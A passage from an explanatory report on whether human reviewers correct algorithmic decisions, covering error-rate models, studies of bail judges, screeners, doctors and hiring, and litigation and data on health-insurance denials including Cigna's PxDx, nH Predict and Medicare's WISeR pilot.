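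None of these experiments tests the right that Colorado is creating. In all of them, a person acts before the lender's final decision, whereas Dana would ask for review after a refusal and could bring evidence that neither the model nor an underwriter had seen. A lender could test this right fairly cheaply. It could review every request, then lend to a random 400 of the people whom the reviewer still turned down. If 17% of them defaulted, the lender would lose about $109,000 on the loans, based on the earlier figures, and would know the default rate among people its reviewers reject to within about four percentage points.

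## Whether human reviewers correct a model's mistakes

When Dana asks for a review, someone at the lender can correct the model's mistake. In other cases, the same person can overturn a correct refusal. Whether review reduces errors depends on how often each happens and on how many mistakes the model makes.

### When review removes more errors than it adds

Suppose a model gets a share *e* of yes-or-no decisions wrong. A reviewer reverses wrong results with probability *d* and right ones with probability *f*. Review then reduces errors only if

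*e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

The left side is the share of cases the reviewer fixes, and the right side is the share the reviewer spoils. The table applies this to a hypothetical reviewer with *d* = 40% and *f* = 3%.

| | 10,000 cases, model wrong in 5% | 10,000 cases, model wrong in 20% | 1,000 appeals, model wrong in 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 500 | 2,000 | 300 |
| Errors the reviewer fixes | 200 | 800 | 120 |
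| Errors the reviewer adds | 285 | 240 | 21 |
| Errors after review | 585 | 1,440 | 201 |

This reviewer improves the weak model's results but makes the good model's worse. The reviewer would have no net effect on a model that is wrong in about 7% of cases.

A better model therefore needs a more precise reviewer. If the model is wrong in 5% of cases, a reviewer who catches 40% of its mistakes will add more mistakes than they correct if they reverse more than 2.1% of its right results. If the model's error rate falls to 1%, that limit falls to 0.4%, or one right result in 250. Even a reviewer who caught every mistake would then have to leave about 99% of the right results alone.

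Reviewing decisions only on appeal can help even when reviewing every decision does harm. If the 1,000 appeals in the appeals column came from the 10,000 decisions in the first column, reviewing only the appeals would cut total errors from 500 to 401, while reviewing every decision would raise them to 585. Real appellants may be less likely to have a good case than those in this example, but this reviewer would still reduce errors as long as the model was wrong in more than 7% of the appeals.

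Errors also differ in the harm they do. Most of the laws send only refusals to a reviewer, who fixes wrongful refusals and adds unjustified approvals. With *a* as the harm from a wrongful refusal, *b* as the harm from an unjustified approval, and *c* as the cost of a review, review is worthwhile if

*e* × *d* × *a* − (1 − *e*) × *f* × *b* > *c*

Suppose a wrongful refusal does $5,000 of harm and an unjustified approval does $2,000. If all 10,000 decisions in the first column are refusals, reviewing them prevents a net $430,000 of harm, even though it increases the total number of errors by 85. That is $43 per review, so reviewing them all isn't worth it if each review costs $60. Reviewing only the 1,000 appeals prevents $558 of harm per review.

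When both kinds of error are equally bad and reviews cost little, a simpler test is whether more than half of the reviewer's overrides are right. In the first column, only 200 of 485 overrides (41%) are right.

### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias lowers *d*, because the reviewer accepts results that other evidence contradicts. The opposite problem, algorithm aversion, raises *f*. It is an undue distrust of algorithms that often begins when people see one make a mistake.

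*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) points out that researchers have mostly studied automation bias and algorithm aversion in different kinds of work. They find automation bias in cockpits, control rooms and medical diagnosis, where a person could in principle find out the truth, and algorithm aversion in forecasting, where even a good model is often wrong. If that pattern holds, Walter's physician is more likely to trust the software too much, and an underwriter looking at Dana's score is more likely to trust it too little.

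Research summarized by De-Arteaga and colleagues finds that complex tasks and time pressure increase overreliance. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people also defer more when an output is harder to check. A physician with three minutes to read 60 pages of scanned notes is short of time and has an output that is hard to check. A heavy workload probably also reduces unjustified overrides, since agreeing is usually quicker. But if a denial takes a page of written reasons and an approval takes one click, a tired physician may start approving everything.

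Rare mistakes are easier to miss. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. If reviewers of AI behave the same way, *d* falls as the model improves, even though the reviewer then has to become more precise. Aversion can also persist when mistakes are rare, because a reviewer who remembers one terrible mistake may distrust a model that is right 99% of the time.

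### People and models together

Many experiments have measured how well people alone, a model alone and the two together perform. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 106 of these experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expresses each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group.

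People working with a model outperformed people alone by 0.64. But they fell short of the better of the two alone by 0.23, and by 0.27 on tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options. The result depended heavily on whether the people or the model performed better alone. When people did, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the model did, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54.

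Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Participants working alone were right 55% of the time, the model 73%, and participants who saw the model's answers 69%. The same researchers repeated the experiment with photographs of birds. People working alone were right 81% of the time, the model 73%, and people who saw the model's answers 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to ignore the model.

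This finding weakens the case for human sign-off when the model is already better than the staff, which is the situation critics care about. It doesn't settle the matter, because in more than 95% of the systems a person saw the model's output and then made the whole decision. Only three experiments divided the work between the person and the model in advance. In those, the combination did slightly better than either alone, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

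Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. By 26 October 2026 it had 1,955 results from 420 papers. People and AI together beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of whichever did better alone by 0.35, so the shortfall persists with more capable models. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task.

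The shortfall of 0.35 comes from only 171 results, because few experimenters tested the AI by itself. The results also combine measures of speed, accuracy and creative quality, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. They included only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to publish, so many of the models were probably out of date. The average matters less to a legislator than the spread around it, which was very wide in both analyses.

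### Judges who overrule a bail score

Professionals with real cases might do better than volunteers looking at hotel reviews. Some of the best evidence comes from *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), which studies bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic American city from 2016 to 2020. For each defendant, a judge received a report with risk scores for missing a court date and for being arrested again, and a recommendation to release or detain. By law, judges could consider only those two risks. They overrode the tool's recommendation in 18% of 37,855 cases. They rejected 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

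As with refused borrowers, nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released, but the court assigned judges almost at random, which let the researchers estimate it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one judge releases 80% of low-scoring defendants and 14% of those released get into trouble, while another releases 90% and 15% do. Extending that trend gives an estimated rate of 16% if a judge released the whole group, as the tool would have done. The researchers then compared each of the 62 judges with the tool at that judge's own release rate, so that leniency alone didn't make a judge look bad.

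The judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the tool, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random.

The remaining 10% of judges beat the tool on accuracy and fairness. They had about as much experience as the others and overrode the tool at similar rates, but fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, which the tool didn't consider, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also grew harsher toward low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant who was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

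Some people can improve on a model, but 90% of the judges in the study didn't, so a law that requires review by "a judge" would mostly get reviewers who don't. A court couldn't easily identify the better judges, because the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise. The setting was also a poor one for human judgment. Judges generally decided from the report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. The study assumes that judges were trying only to prevent missed court dates and new arrests, so a judge with another aim would look unskilled, although the results were similar when the researchers changed the definition of misconduct.

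Public pressure didn't improve judges' decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before a vote, judges facing reelection became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, then returned to normal soon afterwards. The rate of misconduct hardly changed throughout, which suggests that the judges were protecting themselves.

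A recommendation can also give a judge cover to be lenient. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, presumably because a judge who followed it can point to it if something goes wrong. An insurer that wants its physicians to think independently might therefore show them the software's findings without a recommendation to deny.

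### Call screeners and a faulty score

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided a much more encouraging test of whether reviewers correct a model's mistakes. Screeners on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that turned hundreds of administrative records into a risk score from 1 to 20. Screeners needed a supervisor's approval to leave the highest-risk cases uninvestigated.

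For some time the tool miscalculated some of its inputs, often by reading a family's history as zero. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with those the screeners had seen, using 11,802 reports from before and after the launch. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, screeners investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. They were usually right to investigate the reports whose scores were too low, as the county then opened a case for more than half of those families, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

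Screeners were less good at spotting false alarms. They investigated 66% of all the reports that the tool put in the highest-risk group and 57% of those that it put there by mistake, so most of the wrongly flagged families were still investigated. Most of the faulty scores were close to the correct ones, and even a correct score is only a prediction. The study shows that people noticed many bad scores, but it does not show that the screeners and the tool together did better than a working tool would have done alone.

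De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that screeners had heard the call, could look up the original records, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. New employees who have always worked with a score might do worse.

The fault was the same kind of error as the stranger's balance in Dana's file. A screener could catch it because the county's database still had the correct history.

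### Doctors and planted errors

Experiments from before 2025 found that doctors trusted AI both too much and too little. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built up trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

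In a trial published in 2024, doctors made little use of a language model's good advice. Fifty physicians worked through written cases, half of them with the model available. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, those with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided doctors.

Newer trials have planted errors in a language model's advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on a trial that recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored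 14 points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the others, after statistical adjustment, and chose the right main diagnosis 76% of the time, compared with 91% in the other group.

The researchers conclude that the training didn't prevent automation bias. But the doctors also seem to have resisted much of the bad advice. If they did as well as the other group on the three clean cases, they chose the right diagnosis in about 62% of the flawed ones, which would be a higher *d* than the 40% in the table above. Their performance may not be typical, though, because they knew they were in a study, had more than 12 minutes per case, and were given wrong recommendations half the time.

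### Whether reviewers stop discrimination

Lawmakers often expect human reviewers to notice when a model treats a group unfairly. In 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this expectation. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were 528 members of the public who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to return. Each professional earned money according to how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

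One group of professionals decided without seeing a model's grades. A second group saw grades from a model that used gender and nationality and favored men and Germans, and the researchers warned this group that relying on the model could lead them to discriminate. A third group saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored both traits.

The professionals followed the biased model as readily as the fair one, though neither influenced them much. Even when one applicant's grade was far higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Professionals deciding alone favored women, but that preference disappeared with the fair model's advice and became a preference for men with the biased model's.

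Gaudeul and colleagues see algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, because the professionals overrode even the fair model in favor of the kind of applicant they preferred. Incentives probably mattered too, since the professionals earned money for picking good performers, and in the researchers' own checks the biased model predicted performance more accurately than the fair one (about 91% against 85%). In later interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

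Evidence from a real recruiting platform is more favorable. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analyzed 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, from April 2023 to July 2025. Recruiters who searched by hand produced candidate lists that were fairer by gender than the model's. Recruiters who looked at the model's suggestions and then searched for more candidates produced the fairest lists.

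The recruiters chose when to use the suggestions, so the two sets of vacancies may have differed. The study also doesn't show whether the candidates got hired. People may have done better here than in the European experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues because Jobindex hides names, photographs and gender from its recruiters, whereas the experiment displayed each applicant's gender and nationality beside the grades. Hiding a trait from reviewers may do more for fairness than telling them to ignore it.

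Deference can also be much higher than 55%. *BiasLab* (2026) cites an experiment in which people picked a racially biased AI's preferred candidates up to 90% of the time, while people without AI advice chose evenly between groups. These results vary so much that a lawmaker can't be sure how any particular group of reviewers will behave.

### Asking for a judgment first

The European Data Protection Supervisor (2025) warns that adding a person doesn't by itself improve outcomes and that oversight needs careful structure. One obvious way to structure it is to require reviewers to record their own answer before they see the model's.

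In 2022 Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tried this with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who had to commit to a provisional answer were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong, so *d* and *f* both rose.

Whether asking reviewers for independent judgments reduces errors depends on how often the model is wrong. If it raises *d* from 40% to 60% and *f* from 3% to 5%, errors after review fall from 1,440 to 1,200 with the model that is wrong in 20% of cases, but rise from 585 to 675 with the model that is wrong in 5%. For the 1,000 appeals, they fall from 201 to 155. An insurer could therefore reasonably ask for independent judgments on appeals but not on every file.

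The Danish recruiters did well in the reverse order, starting with the model's suggestions and then searching on their own. But they were building a list, so they could add to the model's suggestions without rejecting any, whereas Walter's physician has to say yes or no.

### Giving the reviewer something new

In most of the successes above, the reviewers used facts the model lacked. The screeners had the phone call and the original records, and the best judges paid attention to addiction and mental illness. Angelova and colleagues also cite an experiment in which AI predictions made professional radiologists more accurate on average only when the radiologists also had information about the patient's background.

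For Walter, this suggests that software could find every mention of therapy in the 60 pages and show the physician the original text, instead of a summary to approve. The physician could then phone the therapist about anything unclear.

Explanations of the model's output are a cheaper addition, with mixed results. In their 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, AI help improved people's performance over working alone by more when it included explanations, though this may reflect other features of those experiments. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong answers. An explanation shows the physician why the software recommended denial, but it doesn't help if the software never processed a relevant page.

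### Sending people only the doubtful cases

Human review is more useful when the model has made mistakes in many of the cases reviewed. A model could select such cases itself by referring the ones it is least confident about. This only works if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong, and if people do better than the model on the cases it refers.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether combining a model's answers with people's answers improves accuracy. The study used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI language model, and more than 420 online participants. The questions covered specialist knowledge, fact-checking, long documents and spotting deception. The model alone answered 68.9% correctly. Choosing between its answer and the participants' answer based on confidence raised this to 69.3%.

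The gain could have been larger. The model was wrong and people were right on 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect referral system would have reached about 78%. But the model was often as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. The questions it was least sure about were also hard for people, who got 28.4% of them right unaided, compared with 37.7% for the model.

Xu and colleagues then showed participants the model's two most likely answers with brief explanations. Participants' accuracy on the doubtful questions rose to 38.3%, mostly because they adopted correct suggestions. They didn't get significantly better at questions the model got wrong. Asking people to handle only the uncertain parts of a question helped with long documents and fact-checking, but not with detecting deception.

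The study's participants were members of the public answering exam-style questions without inside information, so a physician who could phone the hospital might do much better. The study is a good reason to test a referral rule before relying on it. An insurer could send its physicians the doubtful files and a random sample of the others, then see which group contained more mistakes.

A warning can also come from a different model. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the recommendations for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a colored light based on the average rating from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other physicians.

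That is a useful gain from a simple change. But the light can't help with mistakes that all the models share, and other models probably detect planted errors more easily than natural ones. If three models can reliably detect a wrong recommendation, an insurer might also ask whether they could block it before it reaches a physician.

### Testing reviewers with known mistakes

Airports have long inserted fake images of weapons into X-rays of luggage to keep screeners alert and find out how many they miss. An insurer that plants test files for its physicians would need some with wrong recommendations to measure *d* and some with right recommendations to measure *f*. If every recommendation were wrong, a physician who overrode them all would get a perfect score.

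Suppose an insurer mixes 100 wrong recommendations and 1,000 right ones into its physicians' queues over a year. If the physicians reverse 40 of the wrong ones and 30 of the right ones, *d* is 40%, give or take about 10 percentage points, and *f* is 3%, give or take 1 point. The insurer could combine these rates with an estimate of the model's error rate to judge whether sign-off is likely to help. It would have to use invented or closed files so that the test doesn't delay any patient's care.

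The planted files expose physicians to errors more often, which should make them more watchful while the testing continues. But practice alone may not be enough. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an article in The Parliament Magazine, describes an experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The article argues that the law should require tests of human oversight. Colorado's Act doesn't require them.

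### Checking the overrides

An institution can test reviewers with planted files, but to learn how they handle real cases it has to check their overrides afterward. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend these checks to detect bias among the reviewers, whose decisions are otherwise final.

Where outcomes eventually become known, as with loans and bail, an institution can assign cases to reviewers at random and compare the results, as Angelova and colleagues did. In health insurance, often no later event shows whether a denial was right. The insurer could instead ask a panel of outside physicians to decide a sample of cases again, without telling them what the software or the first physician concluded. If the panel agreed with only 41 of 100 sampled overrides, the first physicians would probably be adding more errors than they corrected.

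The panel would also have to review cases where the physician agreed with the software, since those include the mistakes nobody caught. With the reviewer from the table and the model that has a 5% error rate, 300 of the 9,515 results the reviewer left unchanged would be wrong. The panel would have to reread 1,000 of those files to find about 30 of the errors. That is expensive, but far cheaper than reviewing all 10,000 cases badly every year. More than one physician should read each file, because the panel will make mistakes too.

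Reviewers need feedback on their own decisions. The professionals in the European experiment complained that they rarely learned whether their decisions had been right, and the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

The people who run a model also need to see its mistakes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes a scheme with separate layers of oversight and applies it to software that transcribes and grades job interviews. If the transcription fails for certain applicants, the person handling an interview can ignore the grade and assess the applicant independently, then report the problem to colleagues who can stop the grading software. At Walter's insurer, a physician who finds page 41 would approve his stay and report that the summary left it out. After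 a few such reports, someone could fix the tool that writes the summaries, so that other patients would no longer depend on a physician reading as far as page 41.

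## What human review has done in health-insurance denials

American health insurers had doctors signing denials long before AI was an issue, so their practice is the longest real test of human sign-off. Sign-off has done little for patients where the insurer decides how long the doctor spends on each case. Appeals have helped patients more, but few patients file them.

### From medical necessity to outside review

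An insurer pays only for care that is medically necessary, which roughly means that accepted medical standards support it for the patient's condition. The insurer defines this in written criteria, such as the requirement that Walter be able to tolerate three hours of therapy a day. It can apply them before treatment, through prior authorization, or afterwards, when the hospital sends the bill. Refusing to pay before treatment can stop the patient from getting the care, whereas after treatment someone else has to cover the bill.

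A patient who disagrees with a denial can file an internal appeal, in which the insurer reconsiders its decision. If the insurer upholds a denial based on medical judgment, the patient can usually ask for external review by an independent organization, whose decision binds the insurer. In urgent cases the reviewer has 72 hours to decide. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) describes a 2023 survey in which only 40% of consumers believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert.

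Doctors also have no part in many denials. On the federal marketplace, where people buy their own insurance under the Affordable Care Act (ACA), medical necessity accounted for only 5% of the reasons insurers gave for refusing in-network claims in 2024. Another 25% were administrative, such as a duplicate bill or missing information, and 36% were listed as "other". The state sign-off laws mostly cover medical necessity, so an insurer that refuses Walter's stay because a form is incomplete may not need a physician to sign off.

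### Doctors who signed in batches

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna had used a system called PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis") for more than a decade. The software checks the diagnosis on a bill against a list of diagnoses Cigna accepts for that test or procedure. If the diagnosis isn't on the list, the claim goes to a Cigna doctor to deny.

According to company records, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director denied 121,000 claims, which would take about 40 hours at that pace, or about three years of full-time work at three minutes a file. A former Cigna doctor said it took 10 seconds to "click and submit" 50 denials.

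Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said the system speeds up payment because software pays correctly coded claims at once. According to *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'* in Becker's, the company says PxDx covers about 50 common, low-cost services, and that a physician reviews each mismatched claim individually, with no more than 50 arriving at a time. Patients have already had the treatment by then, and their doctors can resubmit a claim with a corrected code. The harm is therefore smaller than in Walter's case, but Cigna's response doesn't explain how anyone reviews a claim in 1.2 seconds.

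The economics matter more than the software, which is a lookup list and hardly AI. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, in which a nurse and a doctor read the file, could cost a few hundred dollars. Cigna had therefore paid many small claims without reviewing them. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list, and estimated that this would lead it to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. If a proper review cost $200, reviewing those claims would have cost $3.6 million, more than the savings, so Cigna would have kept paying them.

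A rule requiring doctors to read the files before signing off would have stopped nearly all these denials, because denying a claim would have cost Cigna more than it saved. Patients who needed the test would have benefited, but Cigna would also have paid for tests that patients didn't need.

### What a court made of the button

Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. The insurance plans at issue promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that its doctors did decide, since they used its algorithm. The judge rejected this argument in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), ruling that a director who only "pushes the button" for an algorithm hasn't made the decision the plans promise.

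California law already allowed only a licensed physician or other competent health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary. The judge found that the patients had adequately alleged a violation of that law too, reasoning that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request can't even oversee the algorithm.

At this stage the judge had to assume that the patients' account was true, so the ruling isn't a finding about what Cigna did. The judge looked at evidence on only one question, and Cigna won it by showing that three of the six plaintiffs had not had PxDx reviews, which ended their claims about the system. Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". Two named plaintiffs remain, and in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) both sides proposed a schedule under which they would argue until March 2027 over whether the case can cover other patients.

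### The nH Predict lawsuits

Walter's case more closely resembles the lawsuits over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving the hospital. In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth, which sells Medicare Advantage plans. They allege that the company used the tool to override patients' doctors and cut off care, and that managers told staff to keep stays within 1% of the tool's forecast. Patients brought a similar suit against Humana in Kentucky the next month.

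UnitedHealth denies this. A spokesperson said staff use the tool as a guide to what help a patient may need, and that they base coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan (Becker's, in *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

The UnitedHealth case has moved slowly. A judge let some of the claims go ahead in February 2025. In March 2026 another judge ordered the company to hand over documents, granting six of the families' seven requests at least in part (Becker's, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). By August the two sides were arguing over whether patients could recover part of their premiums, according to the *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026). These steps don't settle whether nH Predict caused any wrongful denials.

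If the families are right about the 1% target, a physician's signature would have meant little. Suppose patients like Walter need 14 days of rehabilitation on average, and half of them need longer. A plan that stops paying for everyone on day 14 will cut off half of them too early, even though the forecast is correct on average. Only someone free to depart from the forecast can prevent that, and under the alleged target, physicians would not have had that freedom.

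### A settlement over automatic denials

The US Department of Labor has also challenged bulk denials in court. On 31 July 2023 it sued UMR, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that runs health plans for employers, over its handling of claims for at least 2,136 plans. The department alleged that UMR had refused emergency-room claims by checking diagnoses against lists, although the legal test is whether a sensible person with those symptoms would have sought emergency care. It also alleged that from 2015 to 2018 UMR denied every claim for a urine drug test without checking whether the test was necessary.

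BenefitsPRO (2023) reports that, according to the complaint, UMR changed the drug-test policy in 2018 after finding that patients had won 98% of their appeals over tests done in emergency rooms. This high reversal rate is strong evidence of bad first decisions because, according to the department, no one had considered the claims before the appeals.

A court approved UMR's $20.25 million settlement in March 2025. The terms include $68.85 for each drug-test claim, with up to $103.27 more for patients who send documents (Bloomberg Law's *UnitedHealth Unit Settles With Labor Department for $20 Million*, 2025). UMR promised not to use either procedure again. The company said the settlement concerned "administrative processes that are no longer in place" (InsuranceNewsNet's *UnitedHealth paying $20.25M to settle lawsuit*). Because UMR settled, no court ruled on the allegations.

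The case was about fixed rules rather than AI, and it ended ten years after the first disputed denial. But it got money to patients who had never appealed, which individual review can't do.

### How many denials are reversed

Insurers defend their denials partly by pointing to appeals. Their trade association, AHIP, told Axios that "an appeal is always available" (*ACA insurers deny 20% of claims*, 2025). The table gives KFF's latest figures. The 2024 prior authorization data come from *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026).

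| Decisions | Denied | Denials appealed | Appealed denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, all prior authorization, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7%, fully or partly |
| Medicare Advantage, standard requests, largest insurers, 2025 | 12% | no figure | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care, standard requests, largest insurers, 2025 | 14% | no figure | 47% |
| Federal marketplace, standard requests, largest insurers, 2025 | 18% | no figure | 43% |
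| Federal marketplace, in-network claims after treatment, 2024 | 19% | under 1% | about 34% |

People often quote the 80.7% as if it were an error rate. Similarly, the families suing UnitedHealth allege that nH Predict is wrong more than 90% of the time, but they take that figure from the share of appealed denials that patients won.

Medicare Advantage plans denied about 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients and doctors appealed roughly 470,000 of those denials and won about 380,000, or 80%. Nobody appealed the other 3.6 million, so the share of all denials that would have failed on appeal could be anywhere from 9%, if all of those were correct, to 98%, if all were wrong. It is probably well below 80%, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case.

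Even a successful appeal doesn't prove that the first reviewer made a mistake, because documents may have been missing from the file, as KFF points out. Suppose Walter's hospital had forgotten to send page 41. The insurer would have been right to say that the file contained no evidence about his therapy, and right to approve the stay once the page arrived, but Walter would still have lost several days in bed.

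The figures also don't separate software's mistakes from people's. Insurers could clear up much of this uncertainty by reporting, for each reversal, what the software had recommended and whether the appeal contained new evidence. They currently don't even have to publish how many appeals the 2025 percentages are based on.

### Whether AI has raised denial rates

Raza, Gerke and Silcox (2026), in *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence*, write that reports of blanket denials made with AI have increased, particularly in Medicare Advantage. The overall denial rate shows no such trend, at 7.4% in 2022, 6.4% in 2023 and 7.7% in 2024.

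The 12% for 2025 isn't directly comparable with the earlier rates because KFF calculated it differently. It covers only standard requests at the largest insurers, and KFF weighted each insurer by its number of members. Insurers that require approval for fewer services tend to deny a larger share of requests, so this weighting raises the average. For example, if two insurers have a million members each, and one denies 13% of one million requests while the other denies 4% of three million, together they deny 6.25% of requests, but the average weighted by members is 8.5%.

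An overall denial rate can also hide a rise in one kind of care. A 2024 Senate investigation found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating more of its reviews. This is the best evidence that automation increased denials, though the company may have tightened its criteria at the same time. The investigation also found that Humana denied care after hospital stays more than 16 times as often as it denied requests in general, a finding the software vendor Kaizen Automation repeats. This evidence is weaker because it compares expensive care with all care, and a company using no AI might show a large gap too.

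### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare, the government's own plan, rarely required doctors to get approval in advance. In January 2026 it began a pilot called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Doctors there now need approval for certain services that the government considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain. Six private companies screen the requests. The government encourages them to use AI, and a clinician must review every denial.

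The companies earn a share of what Medicare saves. Under the rules of CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, a company can earn money for a denial that survives any resubmission or appeal, but it earns nothing for an approval. If such a denial earns $100 and doctors get half of all wrongful denials overturned, the average wrongful denial still earns the company $50. CMS can also cut a company's pay for poor quality, but Cohen (2026) found in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* that low scores reduce it by only 5–10%, which would leave at least $45.

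Appealing is also unusually hard. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that a doctor can appeal only after providing the service and billing for it, so someone has to risk bearing the cost first. The firm also notes that Medicare once paid auditors contingency fees, which led to denials and a large backlog of appeals.

Cohen's employer, the digital-rights group EFF, sued CMS for the program's records. The records show that two companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix, denied more requests than it approved. Virtix Health's *WISeR Model* assures doctors that a board-certified physician reviews every denial. Traditional Medicare denied 22.9% of prior authorization requests in 2024, but those were for different services, so Virtix's rate alone doesn't prove that its physicians were careless. But in March, CMS told the company that its "denial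 patterns" raised questions about whether it was following the program's guidance.

Other problems came more from a rushed start. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that the New Jersey company had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter in February, some for 23 days against a target of three. One request went 83 days without an answer. The Ohio company, Innovaccer, warned before the launch that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve every request until the software was. That was a sensible fallback because patients could still get treatment, but doctors in Ohio later complained of waits lasting weeks.

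Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) describes the first study of the pilot's results. The study compared the six pilot states with the rest of the country. In the first half of 2026, patients in the pilot states received 15% fewer steroid injections than expected and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted services. The gap was widest in the first three months.

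Levin-Scherz (2026) reports in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* that use of services outside the pilot didn't change significantly, which makes it more likely that WISeR caused the drop. The data included patients who aren't on Medicare, so the drop among Medicare patients may have been larger.

The researchers can't yet say whether the care patients went without was wasteful or necessary. Some doctors may have stopped asking for approval. They also can't isolate the effect of AI, because the pilot introduced prior authorization, AI screening and payment for denials all at once. CMS could have learned far more by paying companies a flat fee in three of the six states.

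WISeR may not last. In July the Senate voted 50–46 against taking up a repeal, but a House committee had already approved a ban on funding WISeR. The temporary spending law that keeps it running expires on 11 December.

### Who pays the reviewer

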